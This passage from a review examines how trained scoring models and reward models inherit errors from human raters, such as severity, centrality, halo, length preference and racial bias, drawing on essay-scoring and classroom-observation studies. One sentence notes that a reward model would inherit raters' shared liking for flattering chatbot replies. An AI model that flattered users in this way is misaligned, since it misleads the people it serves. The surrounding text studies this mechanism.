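Random assignment kept each rater's share of the scores the same across all texts. Suppose instead that there are ten essay topics, and a rater who is one point too harsh scored every essay on one of them. The topic now identifies the rater. The average score for that topic is a full point too low, and a judge that can recognise the topic will mark its essays a point too low. The judge's average error across all ten topics is only 0.1 points. Even that small error won't show up if the developer checks the judge on new essays scored by the same people, because the harsh rater will score that topic again.

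The judge's error on a topic is proportional to the share of that topic's essays the harsh rater scored. If the harsh rater scored 70% of them and accurate raters scored the rest, the judge would mark essays on that topic 0.7 points too low. The same applies to anything else visible in the text, such as a writer's first language or a school's usual essay format.

Many scoring systems had this problem because they used a separate model for each prompt. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, report that essay scoring models had always been prompt-specific and were typically built from a few hundred essays each. Such a model inherits errors only from the raters who scored its prompt. If forty raters are split into groups of five, with one group for each of eight prompts, the inherited error has a standard deviation of 0.14 on each prompt, compared with 0.05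 if every rater scores some essays on every prompt. The e-rater version that Attali and Burstein introduced could use one model for all the prompts in a testing programme, and it scored about as well even without the features that depend on a prompt's vocabulary. Without those features, a model has little information that distinguishes topics, so a harsh rater who scored only one topic would lower scores slightly on all topics instead of lowering them a lot on that one.

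Public datasets often lack the information needed to check any of this. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that the two trained humans who scored each ASAP essay differ by only about 1% of the score range. The ASAP documentation does not specify whether the same two people scored every essay, and Uto thinks this unlikely for a dataset of that size. If many raters supplied each of the two columns of scores, strict and lenient ones could cancel out within each column, so individual raters could differ more than the small gap suggests, and a judge could have more severity to inherit. ELLIPSE, a dataset of essays by English learners, has a clearer design, with two raters drawn at random from a pool of 26 for each essay.

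Iverson (2017), in *Impact of Rater Bias on Essay Grade Population Invariance*, simulated how rater bias enters the samples that developers use to build scoring systems. Iverson varied the number of raters available, the number who contributed to each score and each rater's bias, then measured how well a sample of scores recovered the writers' true abilities. Iverson also compared simple random sampling with two equal-allocation designs, which draw the same number of cases from each group. Zhang (2013), in *The Impact of Sampling Approach on Population Invariance in Automated Scoring*, had already compared sampling approaches for e-rater, using real data from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

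The equal-allocation designs recovered ability better than simple random sampling. Some rater factors made a difference, but the amount of bias did not directly affect recovery. This fits poorly with the derivation, in which inherited severity grows with the variance among raters. Averaging over raters might have cancelled most of the bias whatever its size, but that is a guess. Iverson also found that two ways of simulating rater bias added drastically different amounts of error to the scores, so the result may depend on the choice of model. The simulation measured the accuracy of the sample, so it does not show how much of the bias a trained judge would reproduce.

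### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Severity averages out because some raters are strict and others lenient. Halo mostly does not, because by definition it makes a rater's scores on different criteria more alike. Suppose four raters contribute equally and pull each criterion score towards the essay's average by 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%. The mean pull is 30%, so for an essay that deserves 8 for content and 4 for language, the judge learns to give 7.4 and 4.6. It would learn the same scores from forty raters with the same mix of habits.

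A judge still cannot learn halo whose cause is missing from the text it reads. This happens if neat handwriting impressed the raters but the judge reads typed copies, or if a rater's passing good mood lifted all of one essay's scores together. The judge can learn halo that comes from something in the text, such as a fluent opening paragraph that raises the score for argument. The human scores may therefore show more halo than a judge trained on them should inherit.

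Whether centrality, the overuse of the middle of the scale, averages out depends on the panel of raters. Eckes lists an opposite effect, extremity, in which raters overuse the ends of the scale. The two effects could cancel out in a mixed panel, but if most raters cautiously stay near the middle, the judge will learn their average tendency to do so.

Training passes on in full any error that all the raters share, such as rewarding length regardless of quality, no matter how many raters there are or what share of the ratings each provides. Attali and Burstein mention a common finding that a scoring system based only on essay length can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. Longer essays may be better on average, so this does not prove that raters overvalue length, but it does mean that a judge could very easily learn to rely on length. A reward model would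 likewise inherit a shared liking for chatbot replies that flatter the user.

Having raters score the training examples as they normally would cannot remove an error they all share either. *Improving Reliability of AES* (2012), a paper on an automated essay scorer, warns that results suffer if people score the training essays differently from how they score in routine use. That is sound advice for making a judge consistent with an exam's existing standard, but if that standard is too harsh, following the advice will not correct it.

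### Why comparisons cancel severity

A rater who compares two works effectively subtracts one impression from the other:

(quality of A + rater + idiosyncrasy on A) − (quality of B + rater + idiosyncrasy on B)

In a paired comparison, the rater term appears twice and cancels, leaving the difference in quality plus the difference in idiosyncrasy. In *Paired Comparison Methods*, a chapter on comparing the standards of different exam boards, Bramley (2007) gives this cancellation as an advantage of the method, because how good judges think the scripts are in absolute terms does not matter. Bramley credits the proof to Andrich (1978).

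The Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use for reward models, sets the log-odds of preferring A equal to such a difference. If A is better than B by 0.5 logits, a rater prefers A with probability 0.62, however strict the rater is. But if the rater has a 1-logit bias toward B, the difference becomes −0.5 and the probability falls to 0.38.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preferences identify only differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward fits the data equally well. A reward model therefore can't inherit a rater's overall severity. Raters normally compare two replies to the same prompt, so a shift that varies from prompt to prompt also cancels. If one rater handled a whole topic, that rater's harshness would do no damage, but the model would still be trained only on that rater's tastes for the topic.

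Severity cancels only when one rater judges both works by the same standard. If a developer takes A's score from a lenient rater and B's from a severe one, and calls the higher-scoring work the winner, the difference in severity biases the comparison. Severity towards one group cancels only when both writers belong to the same group, so a rater who takes a point off second-language writers will still penalise one who is compared with a first-language writer. Mood is less of a problem, because a generous mood that raises the rater's opinion of both works at once cancels. A central rater keeps the works in the right order and so picks the right winner.

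Preference data combine raters' differing tastes differently from scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks works by their Borda count, which is the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average score. Suppose three of five raters would give A 6 and B 5, and the other two would give A 2 and B 8. The average scores are 4.4 for A and 6.2 for B, so a judge trained on scores by squared error puts B first. In direct comparisons A wins 60% of the time, so a reward model trained on the comparisons puts A first. How strongly the minority dislikes A has no effect, because a comparison records only which work won.

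### Two false signs of inheritance

A judge may look central because its predictions are uncertain. Suppose a developer trains a judge on perfect scores, but the features it can use account for only half the variance in those scores. If the average score is 5, this judge will give essays that deserve a 9 an average of 7, and essays that deserve a 1 an average of 3. The central rater in the first table has the same averages, though no one who supplied this judge's training scores was central.

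The central rater and the judge differ in how well they rank the essays. The rater's scores had a correlation of 1 with the deserved scores, while the judge's would have a correlation of 0.71, because individual predictions scatter around those averages. A narrow spread with poor ranking is consistent with ordinary prediction error, but a judge that ranks well and still avoids the ends of the scale is more likely to have inherited centrality. A spread narrower than the raters' is not evidence of inheritance, because a judge that copied their centrality perfectly would have the same spread as they do.

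Attali and Burstein noted that this shrinkage usually raises agreement with human scores, so a developer who selects models on agreement has no incentive to remove it. They removed it from e-rater by rescaling its scores to match the mean and standard deviation of a single human rater's scores on the training set. This rescaling would pass on the human rater's centrality and average severity even if experts chose the weight of each writing feature without fitting anything to human scores. Attali and Burstein suggest that the scale could be set in some other way when e-rater is the only rater.

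Prediction can also produce what looks like halo, even if the raters kept the criteria entirely separate. Suppose the deserved scores for content and language each get half their variance from a general quality common to both, and the other half from qualities specific to that criterion. The deserved scores then correlate at 0.50. A judge may predict general quality more easily than the specific qualities, because many features of a text reflect it. If it captures 80% of the variance from general quality and 20% of the variance from each criterion's specific qualities, its scores for content and language will correlate at 0.80. If it scored both by length alone, they would correlate perfectly.

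Some developers deliberately train models to give correlated scores on different criteria. *Prompt- and Trait Relation-aware Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring* (2023) describes a model whose training loss ties the similarity of its predicted trait scores to the correlations among human trait scores. High correlations in such a model's output come partly from its design. But if the raters' halo effect had inflated the correlations in the human scores, the loss would pass on that inflation too.

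### Why a judge can agree with a rater better than another rater does

Attali and Burstein fitted e-rater to one human's scores and compared it with a second human. In every programme but one, e-rater agreed with the second human at least as well as the first human did. This suggests that a machine can agree with human raters more closely than they agree with each other, which Attali and Burstein had argued was impossible.

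This happens because two human raters each add their own errors, whereas a judge that has learned an average may add very few. In the invented G study, quality has a variance of 0.50 and one rater's scores on a set of essays have a variance of 0.90, so two raters correlate at 0.50/0.90 = 0.56. A judge that predicted quality perfectly would correlate with either rater at the square root of 0.56, or 0.75. Loukina and colleagues found the same relationship in simulated data, where near-perfect scoring systems correlated at 0.80 with raters who correlated at 0.65 with each other.

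A judge's measured agreement with human raters also depends on how consistent those raters are. Loukina and colleagues compared one simulated system with pairs of raters of varying quality. The correlation between the system's scores and the pair's average ranged from 0.69 for the least consistent raters to 0.86 for the most consistent, even though the system's scores stayed the same. They recommend a statistic called PRMSE, which estimates the share of the variance in true scores that the system explains, after removing the estimated rater error. Across the same pairs, PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. But PRMSE assumes that rater error is random and averages zero, so it treats an error that all raters share as part of the true score.

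Uto derived similar ceilings for quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual measure of agreement in essay scoring, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The theoretical ceiling is the agreement that a perfect judge would reach with the average of two raters, and equals the square root of that average's reliability. The human-like ceiling is the agreement that a judge with as much random error as one human would reach with the same average. It equals the square root of the product of a single rater's reliability and the average's reliability.

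When raters are assigned at random, differences in their severity count as error, so a single rater in the invented G study has a reliability of 0.50 and the average of two has 0.67. The ceilings are then √0.67 = 0.82 and √(0.50 × 0.67) = 0.58. By coincidence, these are almost exactly the averages that Uto estimated for ELLIPSE.

| Average QWK | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two human raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
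| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Uto's scoring model, based on BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| A stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The stronger models come from studies with somewhat different set-ups, so the comparison with them is approximate. Both exceed the human-like ceiling but remain well below the theoretical one. An accurate judge should therefore achieve agreement above the human level, and such agreement does not show that the judge has copied anyone's errors.

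Agreement above the theoretical ceiling would be more suspicious. A judge that learned from one rater could pick up all of that rater's idiosyncrasies. With variances of 0.50 for quality, 0.25 for idiosyncrasy and 0.15 for error, its correlation with new scores from the same rater would be √(0.75/0.90) = 0.91, well above the 0.75 that a perfect judge could reach. A developer who tested the judge only against the rater it learned from would see this high correlation and miss that its correlation with any other rater would be only 0.61.

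Shared errors distort the ceiling, as Uto acknowledges. Suppose again that 0.10 of the apparent quality variance of 0.50 comes from a preference for length that all raters share. A judge that ignored length and measured quality perfectly would correlate with a rater at √(0.40/0.90) = 0.67. A judge that had inherited the preference would reach 0.75, so a developer who picked the judge that agreed more with human raters would pick the one with the error.

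## Experiments that change the ratings a scoring model learns from

The statistical argument implies that a scoring model trained by squared error will learn its raters' average severity in full. A direct test would train the same model on two sets of ratings that differ only in a known rater effect, then compare the two versions' scores for the same new essays. If making the training ratings half a point harsher lowers the new scores by half a point, the ratings caused the change. Few studies have come close to this design, and those few used essays.

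### Training an engine on ratings with known effects

*The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, published in 2018 by Stefanie Wind and four colleagues, addresses the question most directly. They pointed out that developers rarely examine the quality of the ratings used to train essay-scoring engines. They used data from a large writing assessment with human raters to study how rater effects in the training ratings, such as severity and centrality, changed the quality of an engine's scores. They concluded that if the training ratings contain rater effects, the engine's scores "may replicate these effects".

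The abstract gives no effect sizes and doesn't compare severity with centrality. Its conclusion is consistent with an engine picking up all of its raters' severity or only a tenth of it. Wind and colleagues support the claim that inheritance happens, but a developer couldn't use their summary to estimate how many points a writer would lose because of a harsh panel.

### Removing suspect essays

Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018), in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, looked for biased ratings in a training set and removed them. They had 1,840 essays that Brazilian high-school students wrote for a standardised national exam. One rater scored each essay on five aspects, such as formal language and argumentation, and the final score was the sum. Because each essay had only one rater, the researchers could not compare different raters' scores for the same essay. They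 instead inferred bias from the comments that raters had to write to justify each score.

A linguist compiled five lists of Portuguese expressions that might reveal a rater's subjectivity: argumentative phrases ("despite"), presuppositions ("nowadays"), signs of the rater's stance towards a statement, expressions of feeling ("with regret") and intensifiers ("absolutely"). The researchers measured how close each comment on an essay was in meaning to each list, which gave five numbers per comment. They then grouped the essays by the gap between a scoring model's score and the human score, and averaged the five numbers within each group. If the numbers for an essay's comment were far from its group's averages, they treated the score as suspect.

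They removed the most suspect essays from the training set, retrained five kinds of scoring model and tested them on two sets of essays. One set was ordinary exam essays with their original scores. The other was 50 essays that had received similar scores from three linguists, who had unlimited time and were told to be impartial. The table shows agreement, measured by QWK, for the most accurate of the five models, a small neural network.

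| Training essays removed | Agreement with ordinary raters | Agreement with experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.446 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 0.393 | 0.544 |
| 30% | 0.386 | 0.571 |
| 50% | 0.382 | 0.560 |

Removing suspect essays from the training set lowered the model's agreement with the ordinary raters but raised its agreement with the experts, and the other four models showed the same pattern. Amorim and colleagues attribute the drop to potentially biased scores that remained in the ordinary test essays. A developer with only those scores would have concluded that the cleaning had damaged the model. The smaller training set may also have contributed to the drop, but agreement with the experts rose despite it.

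The experiment is weaker evidence about what was wrong with the removed scores. An odd comment might come from a biased rater or a careless one, and removing careless scores would help too. The researchers also didn't measure whether the removed scores were too harsh or too generous, so we can't check whether the model's scores moved in the opposite direction. The expert test is small, and all five models were tested on it, so their agreement is not five independent confirmations.

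### Training on estimated quality

In *Learning Automated Essay Scoring Models Using Item-Response-Theory-Based Scores*, Uto and Okano (2021) kept every essay but trained the scoring model on an estimate of each essay's quality instead of a rater's raw score. The estimates come from item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the MFRM.

The first step is to fit a rater model to all the scores:

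log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = rater consistency × (quality − rater severity − rater's thresholdₖ)

This is the MFRM with separate thresholds for each rater and a multiplier for consistency, two of the extensions described earlier. It has no term for criterion difficulty because each essay gets a single overall score. Under this model, a 4 from a lenient rater is weaker evidence of quality than a 4 from a severe one.

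In the second step, a neural network learns to predict the quality estimates from the essays' text. In the rater model, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so nearly all the estimates lie between −3 and 3. The network's output lies between 0 and 1, so the estimates are rescaled to that range. For example, an essay with an estimated quality of 1.2 gets a training target of (1.2 + 3)/6 = 0.70. Training minimises the squared error between the network's output and these targets.

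The third step turns a prediction back into an ordinary score. If the network outputs 0.70 for a new essay, the essay's predicted quality is 1.2. The rater model then calculates the score each rater would be expected to give an essay of that quality, and the final score is the average across all the raters. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, the lenient rater passed a work with probability 0.73 and the severe rater with probability 0.50. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the final score would be about 0.62, whichever of the two had scored the training essays.

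Averaging over the raters brings back any severity that the whole panel shares, which no rater model can detect from the ratings alone.

### A panel of 38 crowd workers

The ASAP essays come without rater identities, so the researchers had to collect new scores. Okano and Uto (2021) describe the data in *アノテータのバイアスを考慮した記述・論述式自動採点手法*, a Japanese conference paper on scoring that allows for annotator bias. They hired 38 native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to score 1,805 essays on one ASAP topic. Three to five of them scored each essay from 1 to 5, using the published ASAP rubric. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.675 with the original ones.

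Okano (2022), in *評価者特性を考慮した項目反応モデルを組み込んだ深層学習自動採点手法*, a master's thesis on the same project, lists how each person used the scale. Each scored about 195 essays, and their average scores ranged from 3.03 to 4.49. These three raters show how different their habits were:

| Rater | Gave 1 | Gave 2 | Gave 3 | Gave 4 | Gave 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 24 | 16 | 21 | 20 | 114 | 3.94 |
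| 19 | 11 | 47 | 77 | 46 | 14 | 3.03 |
| 31 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 69 | 109 | 4.45 |

Okano describes rater 16 as favouring the ends of the scale, rater 19 as favouring the middle and rater 31 as lenient. Differences in the essays they received might explain some of this, but could hardly explain the 1.4-point gap between the average ratings of raters 19 and 31.

These habits were stable enough to help predict scores. When Okano and Uto used the rater model to predict the score a particular rater would give an essay, the predictions from their most accurate network correlated at 0.773 with the actual scores. The correlation was 0.702 for a network trained on raw scores with no information about the rater.

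### Changing who scored which essay

To test the method, the researchers made ten training sets from the same essays, each time randomly choosing one of the three to five scores available for each essay. They trained a scoring model on each set, used it to score only essays left out of its training, and compared the predictions for every pair of sets. If a model is unaffected by who scored which essay, its predictions should not change from set to set.

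Okano and Uto (2020) report the first results in *アノテータのバイアスに頑健な小論文自動採点手法*, using an earlier version of the data with 37 raters. They used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) in the table measures the typical difference, in score points, between two sets of scores for the same essays.

| Scores compared across training sets | RMSE | QWK |
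| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw human scores | 0.914 | 0.409 |
| Human scores adjusted by the rater model | 0.526 | 0.454 |
| Predictions of a model trained on raw scores | 0.260 | 0.678 |
| Predictions of a model trained on estimated quality | 0.160 | 0.785 |

Changing the raters changed the human scores far more than it changed the predictions of a model trained on those scores, as averaging over raters should. The adjustment made the predictions even more stable.

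Stable differences between raters also seem to explain only part of the disagreement in the human scores. Adjusting for severity, thresholds and consistency raised QWK only from 0.409 to 0.454. Most of the remaining disagreement must come from idiosyncrasy and error, much as unreliability outweighed severity among the Slovenian examiners.

Some of the 0.260 may not be due to the raters. Neural networks start training from random values, so two networks can make different predictions even after learning from identical scores. The published comparison didn't include two models trained separately on the same scores, which would have shown how much difference to expect from chance alone.

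### Why RMSE exaggerates the improvement

RMSE can be low simply because a model's predictions stay close to the average. A model that gave every essay a 3 would have an RMSE of zero across all the training sets but would be useless. Halving every prediction's distance from the average also halves the RMSE, but it leaves the correlation between the sets of predictions unchanged.

The 2021 results show why this matters. Okano and Uto repeated the test with several other scoring models, including one based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Using estimated quality instead of raw scores cut BERT's RMSE from 0.311 to 0.159, but only raised the correlation between its predictions from 0.935 to 0.960. If two sets of predictions have the same average and the same standard deviation, these statistics are linked:

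RMSE = standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

The published figures then imply a standard deviation of about 0.86 for the predictions without the adjustment and 0.56 with it. If the standard deviation had stayed at 0.86, the better correlation would have lowered the RMSE only to about 0.24. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the smaller spread of the predictions. The same calculation for the LSTM, whose RMSE fell from 0.237 to 0.142, gives a similar reduction in spread.

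Okano noticed in the thesis that models trained on estimated quality rarely predicted scores close to 1 or 5, and attributed this to the function that keeps the network's output between 0 and 1. Another likely cause is that the rater model pulls its quality estimates towards the average, because a single score is weak evidence. Okano concluded that correlation and agreement deserve more weight than RMSE in this kind of experiment.

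Okano's thesis also used a more realistic test. In the earlier experiments, the researchers fitted the rater model to every available score to estimate the raters' habits, then cut the data down to one score per essay. A real training set with one score per essay would not allow those estimates, because they require essays scored by more than one rater. Okano therefore kept all the scores for half of the essays and one score for the other half, and compared three approaches: training on averaged raw scores, training on estimated quality in separate steps, and a new version that fits the rater model and the network together.

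| Stability across training sets | Raw scores | Separate steps | Fitted together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, correlation | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| LSTM, QWK | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| BERT, correlation | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| BERT, QWK | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

With BERT, the more accurate model in the earlier tests, neither version was clearly better than no adjustment, and the version with separate steps had a lower QWK. This may be because half of the essays now had several scores, so simple averaging had already removed much of the difference between raters. The newer version still made a clear difference for the LSTM. The benefit of the adjustment evidently depends on the network and on how many scores each essay has, so the large gains in the 2020 paper should not be expected everywhere.

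### What a change of raters leaves untested

The experiment changed each essay's rater at random but kept the same panel of 38 raters in every training set, with about 47 essays each on average, so the average severity of the scores hardly varied. A model that had fully learned the panel's severity would have made much the same predictions every time and appeared stable. The results therefore show how sensitive a model is to the allocation of essays among raters, but not whether a harsh panel produces a harsh model.

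The same ratings could provide a better test. If the essays were allocated evenly, any ten of the 38 raters would together have scored about 1,300 of the 1,805 essays. A researcher could train one model on scores from the ten harshest raters and another on scores from the ten most lenient, using only essays that both groups had scored. The gap between the two models' predictions for new essays, divided by the gap between the two groups' scores, would estimate the share of the difference in severity that the models inherit. Repeating the training with different random starting values would show how much of the gap between the models is due to chance.

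### Later uses of the method

Other researchers have since adopted the adjustment without testing whether scoring models inherit rater errors. *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?*, a comparison of scoring methods for argumentative essays, applied the same idea to essays that at least two people had scored on each trait. To keep the rater model simple, it adjusted for severity but not for centrality or consistency.

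Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, used a scoring model to compare rater panels that had no essays and no raters in common. They trained it on the quality estimates from one group of writers, then had it predict the quality of essays by a second group on the same task. The rater model had already estimated the second group's quality on a scale of its own. Comparing the two sets of figures shows how to convert one scale into the other:

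converted value = A × original value + K

A is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the original estimates, and K makes the averages match. Suppose the second group's original estimates have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the predictions have an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Then A is 0.8 and K is 0.3, so a rater in the second panel with a severity of 0.5 has a severity of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.7 on the first panel's scale.

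Uto and Aramaki report that this method was about as accurate as linking the panels through a few writers whom both had scored. It is a useful substitute when having both panels score the same writers is impractical, but it depends on the scoring model treating both groups of writers alike. If the model scored the second group's style of writing too low, the conversion would make that group's raters look more lenient than they are.

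### Severity, centrality, halo and idiosyncrasy

Severity and centrality have the best experimental support, mainly because Wind and colleagues studied them in the training ratings. Uto and Okano's work adds less about each effect separately because their rater model adjusts for severity, thresholds and consistency together. A gain in stability could come from any of the three.

Idiosyncrasy is harder to assess because changing an essay's rater changes the severity, personal taste and random error in its score all at once. The rater model has no term for one person's liking for a particular essay, so it treats that liking as random error. A network trained on the adjusted scores could still learn any part of that liking that the text predicts.

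None of these experiments measured halo. The crowd workers gave each essay one overall score, and Amorim and colleagues trained their models on the total of the five aspects. This matters because developers increasingly want separate scores for content, organisation and language, which Gaudeau notes are harder for people to produce and prone to bias. Adjusting them for severity alone, as *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?* did, leaves any halo in the training data.

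The scoring models are also old. Amorim and colleagues used hand-designed features such as word counts and spelling errors, and the newest model in the Tokyo experiments was BERT. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fine-tuned a current language model on scores from identified raters and then measured severity, centrality, halo and idiosyncrasy in its output. Results from the older models may not carry over, because a current model can already score essays before it is trained on a panel's ratings. If trained on only a few hundred rated essays, it might keep much of its existing standard, or it might adopt the panel's standard faster than an older model would. Itzhak and colleagues found in a fine-tuning experiment that cognitive biases depended more on pretraining than on instruction data. This gives some reason to expect the first outcome, but the experiment involved no ratings.

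## Trained scoring models compared with the raters who taught them

Comparing a finished scoring model with the people whose scores it learned from takes less work than changing those scores and retraining the model. The comparison shows which errors the model shares with its raters. Some studies add a second model that never learned from those raters. If only the first model shares an error with the raters, their ratings are more likely to be the source.

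### The raters, the encoders and ChatGPT

Hardy's study of classroom teaching is the most detailed comparison of this kind. It uses recordings of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons from about fifty American schools. At least two of the study's 63 raters scored each lesson, rating every 7.5-minute segment from 1 to 3 on 13 items, such as the quality of the teacher's explanations. The raters had backgrounds in mathematics, passed a certification exam and attended regular meetings to keep their standards aligned.

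The raters still differed in severity. On teachers' explanations, these differences accounted for 22% of the variance in scores, while differences between teachers accounted for only 12%. On seven of the 13 items, differences in rater severity accounted for more of the variance than differences between teachers did.

Hardy trained five text encoders, neural networks that turn a transcript into numbers and predict scores from them. Each took about 12 minutes of a lesson as input at a time and predicted all 13 scores at once, plus 12 more from a second rubric. The encoders differed in their pretrained sentence representations or training settings, but all learned from the same ratings. Hardy tested them on lessons left out of training.

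The untrained model in the comparison was ChatGPT. For *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?* (2023), Rose Wang and Dorottya Demszky had prompted it to score four of the 13 items. One of their three prompts described the item briefly, one added a description of each score level, and one asked for reasoning before the score. Hardy treats each prompt as a separate GPT rater.

### Agreement and consistency

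The first test pairs each rater or model with a randomly chosen human who scored the same lesson, and measures how similarly the two rank the lessons. The second is a G study. The table shows the results for the four items that ChatGPT scored and for a fifth item, on developing mathematical generalizations, for which the encoders later had problems.

| Item | Agreement: humans | Encoders | GPT | Generalizability: humans | Encoders | GPT |
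| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Precision of language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Dealing with students' errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Developing generalizations | 0.19 | 0.33 | – | 0.03 | 0.08 | – |

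On all 13 items, the encoders agreed with a human better than a second human did. A model that has learned an average adds little random error, so this result is compatible with both good measurement and inherited bias. The lead was smaller on exact agreement, a stricter measure, where the encoders matched a human's score more often than a second human did on only seven items. *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025) also reports human-level and better performance from models built on sentence representations.

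The G study asks how far a score depends on the teacher, since schools use these scores to judge teachers and not single lessons. The generalizability coefficient here is:

teacher / (teacher + lesson + segment + teacher × rater + remainder)

This measure describes a single score for one segment, and the same teacher's lessons vary, so it is low even for careful raters. Over all items it was 0.114 for the humans, 0.106 for the encoders and 0.007 for the GPT models. It was higher for the encoders than for the humans on eight of the 13 items, but zero for the encoders on three.

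One of the three was teachers' explanations, on which the encoders had seemed excellent when measured by agreement. Hardy had left speaker labels out of the transcripts to imitate a classroom microphone, so the encoders could not tell a teacher's explanation from a student's. They also scored zero on the item about students' explanations. Hardy suggests they had learned speech patterns that accompany high scores but aren't specific to explaining. The human scores on both items depended on the teacher, so the encoders probably didn't get this fault from their raters.

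### Correlations corrected for unreliability

A low correlation between human and model scores may mean that they measure different things, or only that both are noisy. Hardy's third test is meant to separate these explanations. It pairs a human score for one lesson with a model's score for a different lesson by the same teacher, correlates the scores across many such pairs, and divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two generalizability coefficients.

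For the item on students' errors, the human and encoder coefficients are 0.13 and 0.10, and the square root of their product is 0.114. Dividing by 0.114 would turn a raw correlation of 0.08, which looks negligible, into 0.70. For the item on teachers' explanations, the encoders' coefficient is zero, so the calculation would require dividing by zero. Hardy concludes that some of the impressive agreement found earlier may be spurious.

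The corrected correlation was 1.0 between humans on every item and 1.0 for the encoders on most items. It was low for the GPT models, so noise does not explain their poor agreement with the raters. Hardy warns that 1.0 does not mean a perfect relationship, because non-random errors can also produce it. An inherited bias would be such an error. Suppose the raters marked a teacher down for dialect in every lesson, and the encoders learned to do the same from the words in the transcript. Both sets of scores would be too low in every lesson, which would raise the corrected correlation.

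### Bias, variability and the teacher's race

For the fourth test, Hardy used the hierarchical rater model to estimate a bias and a variability for every human and every model. Hardy reports that the encoders were at least as good as the humans on three of the four shared items, and that the result on students' reasoning was unclear. The GPT models were worse on all four, and their scores changed little from one item to another.

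An encoder that had fully inherited the raters' average severity would still look good on this test, because the estimates are relative to the group.

The fifth test estimates each rater's bias separately for Black and White teachers. Hardy reports an average difference of −0.62 on a standardised scale, meaning that raters scored Black teachers more severely, and discusses it mainly as a problem with the GPT models. The GPT models' tendency to stay near a single score also seemed weaker when the teacher was Black. Hardy thinks unfamiliarity with African-American English may be responsible. The encoders were at least as fair as the humans on the four shared items.

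However, all five encoders were biased against Black teachers on the developing generalizations item, where they had outperformed the human raters on both agreement and generalizability. The bias may even have raised their generalizability coefficients, because penalizing the same teacher across lessons makes that teacher's scores more consistent.

Fewer than 1% of the training scores on this item were the highest score. Hardy's explanation is that the encoders overfitted to a small and possibly biased sample. If raters had withheld top scores from Black teachers who deserved them, the encoders would have inherited that error. But even without rater bias, the few top-scoring lessons may have come mostly from White teachers, and the encoders could have learned to associate their phrasing with top scores. The study can't show which happened, and raters agreed so little on this item that their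 scores are weak evidence of what each teacher deserved.

Hardy found one human rater who was much harsher towards Black teachers, especially on an item about unclear presentation. Raters scoring that item have to decide what the teacher was trying to say, which is harder for someone unfamiliar with the teacher's dialect. If all 63 raters had contributed equally, the average would have moved by one sixty-third of this rater's extra harshness. Hardy does not report whether the encoders learned any of it.

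Hardy warns that a model would carry any bias its raters held on average, especially on the second rubric, where only 19 raters supplied the scores and each lesson had one rater. If raters scored equal shares and severity varied as much among the 19 as among a group of 63, the typical inherited severity would be √(63/19), or about 1.8, times as large with 19 raters as with 63. This is a prediction from how training works, and Hardy's tests had no outside standard that could have revealed such a bias.

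### Adding a model to a human rater

The last test is a D study of a school administrator who watches 15 minutes of a lesson while a model scores all of it. Hardy projects that one administrator who observed two lessons with a group of three encoder models would produce scores as dependable as two administrators who each observed five different lessons. That would take two visits instead of ten, which is how Hardy arrives at an 80% saving. Adding the GPT models instead would make the administrator's scores less dependable.

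Nobody has tried this in schools, and any error that stays the same from lesson to lesson makes the projected results look better. Hardy advises against using the encoders in practice, even with a human involved.

### A trained scorer stricter than its raters

Hardy's encoders stayed close to their raters' standard, but not all trained models do. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* compared three trained human raters, a machine-learning model trained on human scores, and GPT-4 prompted with the rubric and three scored examples. They gave a 0 or a 1 to each written answer from 187 science teachers, who had watched three classroom videos and commented on the students' ideas (task I) and on how the teacher in the video responded (task II).

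In the published estimates, a higher number means a more lenient rater, the opposite of the usual convention. The table reverses the signs so that a higher number means a stricter rater.

| Severity in logits | Task I | Task II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human BD | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Human AG | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| Human ZB | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Trained model | 0.37 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4 | −0.93 | −5.19 |

The variance between raters rose from 0.25 in task I to 6.34 in task II. The study attributes the increase to the second task's need for interpretation, but most of it comes from GPT-4, since the three humans were within 0.6 logits of one another. In task II, GPT-4 was 6.79 logits more lenient than the trained model, so an answer with a 5% chance of credit from the trained model would have a 98% chance from GPT-4.

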